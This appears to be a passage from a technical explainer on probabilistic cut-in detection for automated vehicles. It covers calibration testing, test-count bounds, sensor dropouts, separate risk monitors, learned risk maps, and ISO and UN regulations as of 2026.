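| Probability of beginning a cut-in | Average time until one begins | Belief after 3 high readings | First above 65% |
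|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 seconds | 91% | 3rd reading |
| 0.002 | 50 seconds | 50% | 4th reading |
| 0.0003 | 5.6 minutes | 13% | 5th reading |
| 0.00003 | 56 minutes | 1.5% | 6th reading |

With each row of the table, recognition takes one more reading, or 0.1 seconds, which is a small delay for such large changes in the parameter. The probability is far more sensitive. After the same three readings it ranges from 1.5 to 91 per cent, and a rule that compares expected costs uses it directly. The table also shows the effect of using a rate from the open motorway near a busy exit, where drivers change lanes much more often.

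Recordings can supply the rate of ordinary lane changes, but the parameters that matter most for emergency braking describe rare events, such as how often a driver pulls out despite a car alongside. Dividing the 38 near-crashes that Olleja and colleagues used among four speed ranges, wet and dry roads, and day and night would leave an average of between two and three per combination.

Three observed events are consistent with a true average of 0.6 to 8.8. If the estimate of 0.0003 in the table came from three events, the true value could plausibly lie between 0.00006 and 0.0009. After four high readings, the belief should then be between 17 and 74 per cent, but the network would report 50.

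Designers can account for uncertainty in the network's parameters by learning a distribution for each one instead of a single value, then running the network with several sets of values drawn from these distributions. If the car should brake under every set, the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. If the sets lead to different decisions, the designer still has to choose which one to follow, and always following the most alarming one causes needless braking. Running the network ten times also takes ten times the computation of running it once.

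Near misses and other traffic conflicts are more common than crashes, and Kalantari and colleagues report that serious conflicts correlate well with crashes. But setting a braking threshold requires knowing the share of conflicts that end in a collision, which a correlation does not give.

### Hazards that are not on the list

Suppose a car in the next lane has lost its grip and is rotating while it still slides straight ahead. The network includes only two explanations, "keeping lane" and "cutting in". The readings, a large heading angle and hardly any sideways speed, have a probability of one in 100,000 if the driver is keeping lane and one in 10 million during a cut-in. Both explanations fit very badly, but Bayes' theorem divides by the sum over both, so the result doesn't show how poor the fit is. The network gives lane keeping a probability of 99.96 per cent.

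Adding an "unknown" state changes these probabilities. If the state has a prior probability of 0.1 per cent and produces such readings 5 per cent of the time, its posterior probability is 84 per cent, and that of lane keeping falls to 16 per cent. The 5 per cent figure is low because the state has to cover many kinds of strange behaviour. Both numbers for the unknown state are guesses, and they cannot be estimated from data because nobody has recordings of everything left off the list. Ordinary sensor glitches will also trigger this state. If one frame in 1,000 contains a glitch, then at ten frames per second there is a glitch every 100 seconds on average, far more often than a car spins. The ego vehicle also cannot determine from an "unknown" result whether to brake or swerve.

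A related check uses the denominator of Bayes' theorem, which the filter already computes but which the final probabilities don't show. An unusually low value means that the sensor measurements were unlikely under the model. In the spinning-car example, the value is about one in 100,000.

Comparing sensor readings with the model's predictions can still miss a serious error. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) tests a filter that tracks a simulated drone. A measure of how far the readings differed from the filter's predictions averaged 0.55, whereas a correct model would average 3, so the readings matched the predictions more closely than expected. Yet the squared errors in the drone's estimated state were about six times as large as the filter predicted. The paper attributes this to effects that the two-dimensional filter cannot represent,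 and changing the assumed sensor noise would have improved one measure only by making the other worse. A persistent bias in the readings could escape the check in the same way, because each reading would agree with a prediction based on earlier readings with the same bias.

### Lost lane markings and hidden vehicles

The Daimler network needs lane markings to calculate its lateral evidence. Weidl and colleagues add that some errors remain even when the markings are visible. If the estimated curve of the lane does not reach the vehicle ahead, the software cannot work out that vehicle's angle in the lane.

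Leaving a missing reading blank is safer than filling in a harmless value. Suppose the sensors lose a car for two steps and then report a high sideways speed. In the worked example, the probability of a cut-in rises from 2 per cent to 35 per cent if the software left the two missing readings blank, but only to 18 per cent if it recorded them as "low". A learned model can have the same problem. *When Every Millisecond Counts* (2025) describes a failure in which a detector missed an object until it was very close. The risk score was still only 0.56, because the model's memory contained no earlier detections.

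Even leaving a missing reading blank can mislead the network if readings go missing more often in dangerous situations. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out that brief missed detections, broken tracks and confused identities tend to cluster where two road users are negotiating who goes first. A network can allow for this with a variable for visibility. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of a vehicle ahead of the drifting car, and the sensors detect it with probability 0.95 if the view is clear and 0.1 if a lorry blocks it. When they detect nothing, the probability that a vehicle is there falls to 5 per cent with a clear view but only to 47 per cent behind the lorry. The extra variable adds computation and makes the system more cautious around every lorry.

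It is hard to tell when the detector has missed something. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested a lidar detector on 6,019 frames. In 15 per cent of them, the detector missed or badly misplaced at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car, and the rest of the software received no warning. The detector's confidence was misleading as a sign of these errors, probably because crowded scenes contain both more missed objects and more that are easy to detect.

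The monitor checks the detector's internal activity over several frames for signs of failure. When set to catch 95 per cent of the frames in which the detector misses a road user, it also raises an alarm on 76 per cent of the good frames. An alarm therefore raises the probability of a missed road user from 15 to only 18 per cent. At the same setting, a version that sees one frame at a time raises an alarm on 82 per cent of the good frames, so using several frames helps a little, but the alarm is still too unreliable for a car to brake on.

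Memory can compensate for a short run of missed detections. For a stopped car ahead, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) assumes a tracker that drops an object after nine consecutive misses, and calculates that five more misses lead to a crash. Keeping lost objects for longer would help here, but it would also make the ego vehicle brake for objects that were never there.

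### How to test whether 90 per cent means 90 per cent

Evaluators test calibration by taking every case where the network gave a cut-in a probability near 90 per cent and counting how many turned out to be cut-ins. Repeating this for each level of probability gives a reliability curve, which plots observed frequency against stated probability. A calibrated network's curve follows the diagonal. If only 70 per cent of the "90 per cent" cases were cut-ins, the network is overconfident at that level.

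The precision, recall and lead times that the Daimler group published do not measure whether the network's probabilities are accurate. A network that gave every real cut-in a probability of 70 per cent and everything else 60 per cent would have perfect precision and recall at the 65 per cent threshold, but its probabilities would be nearly meaningless.

Scoring rules summarise the quality of the probabilities in one number. With $p$ the stated probability and $o$ equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, two common ones are

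$$\text{Brier}=(p-o)^2,\qquad \text{Log}=-\ln\left[o\,p+(1-o)(1-p)\right]$$

Lower scores are better under both rules. The rules are "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If an event happens 20 per cent of the time, always forecasting 20 per cent gives an average Brier score of 0.16, while always forecasting 0 per cent gives 0.20 and always forecasting 50 per cent gives 0.25.

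The choice of scoring rule matters for rare hazards. If the network assigns a crash a probability of 1 per cent and the crash happens, the Brier score is 0.98. If it assigns 0.01 per cent instead, the Brier score is 1.00, which is hardly any worse, but the log score doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. A model that always returned the average hazard rate of one in 10,000 would have an excellent Brier score of 0.0001 but would be useless for deciding when to brake.

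Checking small probabilities also takes a lot of data. Among 1,000 separate situations with a stated hazard probability of 1 per cent, a calibrated network would usually see between 4 and 17 hazards, so even 1,000 situations are too few to reliably distinguish 1 per cent from 1.5 per cent. The situations have to be separate because frames of the same car, recorded ten times a second, are not independent cases.

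Published calibration figures are easier to find for the tracking filters that supply a network's inputs than for the probability of a cut-in. Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram (2026), in *CANMOT*, tested Kalman filters that track road users in nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. They compared the squared error with the uncertainty the filter stated:

$$\mathrm{NEES}=e^{\top}P^{-1}e$$

Here $e$ is the error in the estimate and $P$ is the filter's own covariance matrix. The test covers nine quantities, so a consistent filter scores 9 on average, and its errors exceed the 95 per cent bound in 5 per cent of cases.

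| How the noise levels were set | Tracking score | Average NEES | Errors beyond the 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement noise from data, motion noise tuned | 73.5 | 20.4 | 24.6% |
| Both tuned for each type of road user | 73.8 | 2,092 | 93.8% |
| Both tuned, shared by all types | 73.3 | 1,903 | 96.1% |

The filter with the best tracking score had errors roughly 15 times as large as it estimated, while the error estimate of the filter in the first row was off by a factor of about 1.5. Tuning for accuracy improved the tracking score by 0.3 points but made the calibration much worse. Osterburg and colleagues tuned and tested on the same recordings, so results on new roads could be worse.

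Filters that estimate a vehicle's own position have a similar problem. In *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (2026), three lidar-based filters were typically accurate to within 0.3 metres, but the regions that should have contained the true position 90 per cent of the time almost never did. The paper's suspected cause is the filters' shared design, which treats the map as exact. A method that kept a window of several scans was much less overconfident, though still not consistent, so keeping past slices may have a benefit that lead times don't measure.

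The Daimler network takes its noise levels from a Kalman filter, so if the filter understated the noise, the network's probabilities would be wrong too. In the earlier example, a car is measured at 0.30 metres from the marking, with a stated error of 0.10 metres. If the true error were 1.5 times as large, the probability that the car is really within 0.20 metres of the marking would rise from 16 to 25 per cent.

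### Correcting overconfidence

*Mitigating Overconfidence in Nonlinear Kalman Filters via Covariance Recalibration* (2024) describes inflating the stated uncertainty as a widely used remedy for overconfidence. It also warns that overconfidence in nonlinear filters grows as sensors improve, because the filter's approximations then account for more of the total error. In a network with yes-or-no readings, a comparable correction gives each reading less weight. If a high reading multiplies the odds of a cut-in by 2.6 (the square root of seven) instead of seven, three high readings give a probability of 47 per cent instead of 93. The probability then reaches the 65 per cent recognition threshold on the fourth reading instead of the second, even when the readings are independent.

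Another option is to correct the network's output without changing the network. Kalantari and colleagues convert the model's scores into observed frequencies by fitting either an S-shaped curve (Platt scaling) or a rising step function (isotonic regression), and choose whichever has the better log score on validation data. This takes little computation, but it corrects the probabilities only on average. Suppose that cases with a corrected probability of 50 per cent are split equally between day and night, and that 70 per cent of the day cases and 30 per cent of the night cases are cut-ins. The reliability curve looks perfect even though the probability is wrong in every case.

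### Limits on where the other car could be

Reachability analysis uses a car's physical limits, so it needs no probability for what the driver intends. A forward reachable set contains every position the car could physically reach. At a sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, for example, a car can move 1.5 metres in one second and 6 metres in two. If the ego vehicle stays clear of the whole set, the other driver's intention doesn't matter. But on a motorway, almost every car in the next lane could be in front of the ego vehicle within two seconds, so a system that braked whenever a reachable set overlapped its path would brake constantly.

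Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving*, combine such limits with probabilities. They calculate a backward reachable set, which contains all the relative positions and speeds from which the ego vehicle could not avoid a collision if the other driver did the worst possible thing. This calculation is slow, but they do it in advance, and the car only looks up the result. Outside the set, the situation is safe whatever the other driver intends. Inside it, a neural network predicts the other car's acceleration from its recent history, without the Markov assumption, and the system adds up the probabilities of all the positions where the two cars would overlap.

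The prediction also becomes less certain when recent forecasts have been poor. For example, suppose the system gives 99 per cent weight to a narrow forecast with a typical error of 0.5 metres per second squared, and 1 per cent to a wide one with a typical error of 2. If the car's actual acceleration then differs from the forecast by 2 metres per second squared, the weight of the wide forecast jumps to 82 per cent. The range of likely positions widens at once, even if no state in the model describes what the driver is doing. A sensor glitch can produce the same jump, and a wider range can cause more false alarms.

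The guarantee of safety outside the backward set depends on the assumed acceleration limits and on correct measurements. If the sensors miss a vehicle, the system computes no reachable set for it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the worst from every driver makes the set too cautious, so they use it only to rule out danger and base the braking decision on the estimated probability.

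## What would show that such a model is safe enough to rely on?

A safety case is a document in which a manufacturer argues that its car is safe, making specific claims and giving the evidence for each. For the cut-in network, one claim might be that on dry motorways with visible lane markings, it misses no more than one dangerous cut-in in a thousand. The claim must state these conditions because results from dry motorways are little evidence of how the network would perform on a wet ring road at night. The safety case also needs a limit on false alarms at the same threshold.

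The response time also needs a limit, measured from the other car's first sideways movement to the moment the brakes take hold. Limiting only the computing time would leave out the wait for sensor readings, which is far longer. In the worked example of filtering, the network needs two high readings to pass the 65 per cent recognition threshold. Readings arrive every 0.1 seconds, while inference takes a few milliseconds.

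Finally, the safety case has to describe what the car does in conditions the network can't handle. If the lane markings disappear, the network may return a low probability of a cut-in because it has no evidence of one, and the car should not treat that as a sign of safety. It could leave a larger gap and fall back on a fixed rule for time-to-collision. An automated car could also slow down or ask the driver to take over. These responses carry risks too, so the safety case also needs evidence for them.

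### The rules as of December 2026

Two ISO standards cover different kinds of hazard. ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers hazards caused by faults in a car's electronics and software, such as a damaged memory cell that changes a transition probability from 0.02 to 0.5. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that can arise even when the system runs as designed. For example, the network could cause a crash because an expert chose the wrong probability or because the car misread a lane marking.

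ISO/PAS 8800, a preliminary specification from 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles. Iberraken and Adouane classify Bayesian networks as AI, but part of the guidance concerns training data, which a network with hand-set tables doesn't have. A manufacturer would still have to justify the source of the numbers in those tables.

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but UN vehicle regulations bind the countries that apply them. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, has been in force since 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the treaty record of the United Nations (2020). It contains the careful-driver model, which braked later than most real drivers in the near-crashes that Olleja and colleagues studied. Governments are still amending the regulation. In September 2026, the United Kingdom and Germany proposed aligning its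 safety management provisions with those for driver assistance, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two versions. The UN Regulation is binding in places that apply it, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that a wider group, including the United States and China, can choose to write into national law.

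The binding version, draft Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but the United Nations' (2026) formal notice of 30 July gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), last consolidated in March 2026.

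Under the new UN rules, a manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, a safety case and credible test environments. It must also monitor its cars after they go on sale and record safety data. The rules rely more on these requirements than on fixed tests, so the manufacturer has to justify its own failure rates. The car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but the draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers explain how they define such a driver, without presuming that any one approach is better. A manufacturer could therefore choose a weak benchmark, such as the careful-driver model.

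A June 2026 proposal to amend the global template, listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have manufacturers document the limits of each simulation tool. The cut-in simulator's limits would include its apparently exact sensor readings and its lack of cars that drift without changing lanes.

All of this applies to systems that do all of the driving under certain conditions. The new rules don't cover a network that only warns a human driver or brakes in an emergency, although a sensible manufacturer would still want the same evidence.

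### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials. The probability that it never fails is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a perfect record would still occur one time in 20:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A perfect record in a few hundred trials therefore proves much less than it seems to.

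| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 175 | 1.7% |
| 336 | 0.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

The second row matches a real result, in which Wang's dynamic network with learned parameters raised no false alarms in 175 sequences without a lane change. At the upper bound, the network would raise 1.7 false alarms an hour in a car that met 100 such situations an hour. The first row is the number of cut-ins by other cars in the 2016 Daimler test. The dynamic network missed six of the 29, so its true miss rate could be as high as 37 per cent. Even with no errors on all 336 sequences, the true failure rate could have been almost one in a hundred.

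Each failure raises the number of trials needed. The bound becomes about 4.7/$n$ after one failure and 6.3/$n$ after two. To support a target of one failure in a million trials, a manufacturer needs 3 million trials with no failures or 4.7 million with one.

A system that only just meets the target will probably fail such a test. If its true failure rate is one in a million, it has a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3 million trials without a failure. To pass nine times out of ten, it would need a failure rate of about one in 30 million.

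The recordings in *An Accelerated Testing Approach for Automated Vehicles with Background Traffic* contain a lane change with a shrinking gap about every 18 kilometres. At that rate, collecting 3 million trials on the road would take about 55 million kilometres of driving. Nearly all of these lane changes would be harmless, so the test would provide far more evidence about false alarms than about missed hazards.

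The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and represent the conditions in which the car will be used. If a hundred cut-ins are recorded with the same camera on one sunny afternoon, a fault in that camera could affect them all, and they provide no evidence about rain. If engineers change the network after a failure, the earlier trials no longer count in full, because the change may have introduced a new error elsewhere.

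Simulation can easily supply millions of trials, but the bound then applies only to the simulated traffic. To estimate a rate for the road from the cut-in study's grid of test cases, the researchers would have to weight each combination of speeds and gap by how often it occurs in real traffic. Even three million simulated runs with perfect lane markings would provide no evidence about how safe the model is when the markings are worn.

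### Is an explainable network easier to approve?

Talluri and colleagues describe Bayesian networks as interpretable and expect their model to help make efficient safety validation possible. Iberraken and Adouane consider functional safety hard to guarantee for learned systems that go straight from sensor data to driving commands, mainly because nobody can see how these systems reach their decisions.

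A reviewer really can inspect more of a small Bayesian network. The graph shows which variables the designer connected, and the tables show every assumed probability. The contribution of each piece of evidence is also visible. In the three-node network for the drifting car, the odds of an intended cut-in are

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times\frac{0.70}{0.10}\times\frac{0.60}{0.20}=\frac{1}{19}\times 7\times 3\approx 1.1$$

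The sideways drift multiplies the odds by seven, and the position near the marking multiplies them by three. If the car brakes for no reason, an engineer can trace the error to one of these factors. An engineer can't read such factors from the weights of a large neural network.

Inspection can find errors that tests miss. For example, checking the units in the cut-in study's time-to-collision formula reveals an apparent misprint.

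A reviewer cannot tell whether the probabilities in a table are right just by reading it. For example, 0.02 and 0.0003 both look like reasonable values for the chance that a driver begins a cut-in at the next step, and the reviewer needs data to tell which is correct. An explanation can even make a wrong number more persuasive by giving a sensible account of the driver's intention.

The network's behaviour also becomes hard to predict when many time slices interact. In the example of a long-lasting sensor fault, a second high reading made a cut-in slightly less likely, although every table in the model was simple. The cut-in network has 15 slices, and its measured offset and lateral speed alone can form more than 10⁴² sequences, too many to check one by one. A reviewer can follow the calculation for a single sequence after the event, but that does not show how the network will respond to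 a different one.

Explainability may reduce testing in a few places. If the graph has no variable for the other car's colour, testers can check the network without repeating every cut-in with cars of each colour, though they still have to do so for the camera software that detects the cars. The new UN rules are technology neutral, as Siddartha Khastgir notes in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), so an explainable model probably gets no automatic advantage. Explainability makes the argument in a safety case easier to write and criticise, but hardly reduces the number of trials needed.

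### A separate risk monitor

A manufacturer could use two systems so that each can be less reliable on its own. Suppose the main driving system and a separate monitor each miss one dangerous cut-in in a thousand. If their failures are independent, both miss the same cut-in only once in a million, and about 3,000 trials without a failure would support the one-in-a-thousand figure for each system. But the benefit depends on how different the two systems are. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as a dirty windscreen in front of a shared camera, they fail together about once in 10,000 cut-ins.

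*Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) describes a monitor of this kind called SINADRA (Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment). The same fault can be harmless on an empty road and dangerous behind a braking lorry, so SINADRA uses a Bayesian network to estimate the risk from features of the current situation. It treats the driving system as a black box. *LADRI* (2024) has the same goal but uses machine learning instead of a Bayesian network.

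Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, tested a monitor that works from a bow-tie diagram. Threats, such as a pedestrian crossing the road, are on the left. The loss of control they can cause, here approaching an obstacle too fast, is in the middle, and the collision is on the right, with barriers between the three. In the test car, the first barrier was the neural network that drove it, and the second was automatic emergency braking.

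The calculation multiplies the rate of threats by the probability that each barrier fails. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the car meets ten obstacles an hour, the driving system fails to slow down for 1 per cent of them, and emergency braking then fails in 5 per cent of those cases. The collision rate is 10 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.005 an hour, or one collision every 200 hours. If a blurred camera raises the first failure probability to 10 per cent and heavy rain raises the second to 20 per cent, the rate rises to one collision every five hours, and the monitor could then command the car to stop.

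Hartsell and colleagues estimated the failure probabilities from simulations, including 300 for the barrier that deals with other vehicles. For a condition that occurred in $n$ scenes, $k$ of which ended in failure, their estimate is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. If a blocked camera occurred in only ten scenes and caused no failures, the estimated failure probability is 8 per cent, but its 95 per cent upper confidence bound is 26 per cent. The method also assumes that the barriers share no causes of failure other than the conditions it monitors.

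In 608 simulated runs, higher risk estimates were associated with more collisions, although the monitor overestimated the danger when its estimate exceeded one collision a minute. Its changing estimates fitted the outcomes better than a constant rate did, even though the researchers had calculated the constant rate from those same outcomes. On average, the observed number of collisions in a run was about 5 per cent more probable under the monitor's estimates than under the constant rate. This is clear evidence that the monitor detects differences in risk, but the improvement per run is small.

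The test car collided 0.83 times a minute on average, so these results are weak evidence about a car that crashes once in millions of kilometres. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling would rarely produce failures in a more refined system. They compared estimated collisions with actual ones but did not measure how many the monitor could prevent.

The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds. The detectors that supply its inputs, especially the one that flags unfamiliar camera images, raised the time for a full cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. At the closing speed in the motorway example, the gap shrinks by 1.6 metres in the added time. Running the detectors in parallel would avoid delaying the driving system, but the risk estimate would still arrive late.

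A monitor is most useful when it has its own sensors and a simple task, because engineers can test it separately and keep it unchanged when they update the driving system. Its main drawback is that it can intervene needlessly. The lidar monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues tested raised an alarm on 76 per cent of good frames, and a car that stopped each time would itself be a hazard. A monitor for slow changes, such as fog or a failing sensor, can respond more slowly and mildly than one that has to stop the car when another vehicle cuts in.

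### Risk estimates inside the driving model

Several 2026 systems build the risk estimate into an end-to-end model, which learns to turn sensor data directly into a planned path. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, train a model to produce a map of risk around the car as well as a path. Since nobody knows the true risk at each point, hand-written rules supply comparisons between pairs of points. A point where the ego vehicle and another car would be at the same time counts as riskier than one where their paths merely cross at different times. For each pair, training minimises

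$$\max\left(0,\ \gamma-y_{ij}(r_i-r_j)\right)$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the predicted risks, $y_{ij}$ is 1 if the first point is riskier and −1 if the second is, and $\gamma$ is the required margin. Only the difference between the two risks matters. Adding 10 to every value on the map would leave the result unchanged, so the values are not probabilities and a designer cannot compare them with a 1 per cent threshold for braking.

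Even so, the risk model collided on fewer simulated routes than the strongest comparison model, with at least one collision on 35 of 220 routes (15.9 per cent) rather than 50 (22.7 per cent). If the two sets of runs were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in either direction about one time in 14. Both models used four frames of sensor data. With a single frame, the risk model collided on 25.5 per cent of routes and its counterpart on 20.5 per cent, so the benefit appeared only when the model had data on recent movement.

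Tian and colleagues also tested their model without the risk map, and its overall driving score fell from 88.8 to 62.4. This drop probably exaggerates the map's contribution, because the comparison model, which never had a risk map, scored 85.7.

In *READ*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) learn a smooth risk map for the next 4 seconds. They train it to give high values off the road and where other road users will be, and low values along the path that a human driver took. Adding it to two existing planners raised their driving scores from 84.0 to 84.6 and from 89.1 to 90.0. Their scores for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 97.7 to 97.8 and from 98.7 to 99.0.

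Engineers can query this map along any proposed path, and the system can adjust a path if its average risk is too high. But an average can hide a short stretch of high risk. If one of eight points on the path has a risk of 0.8 and the others have none, the average is only 0.1. The map and the planner also share an internal representation of the scene. If that representation leaves out a motorcycle, the planner may steer towards the motorcycle while the map shows no risk there.

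The quality of the risk estimate limits the benefit of using risk information. *Driving on Registers, Reasoning on Risk* (2026) reports a driving score of 0.9367 without risk information, 0.9400 with predicted risk and 0.9506 with the true risk. Predicted risk therefore gave about a quarter of the improvement that the true risk gave. The main remaining weakness was forecasting how the risk from moving road users will change.

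A planner with a built-in risk estimate can choose a safer path before an emergency develops, whereas a separate monitor can usually only reject a path or stop the car. But the built-in estimate cannot serve as independent evidence in a safety case, and retraining the model may change the risk map and the driving at the same time.

A dynamic Bayesian network that controls the brakes directly avoids some of these problems, since its output is at least meant to be a probability and designers can set its threshold according to how much harm each kind of mistake would do. But nothing checks its errors before they reach the brakes. The same network would be easier to justify as a monitor alongside a learned planner, provided it received its measurements from a separate radar and not from the planner's list of detected vehicles.
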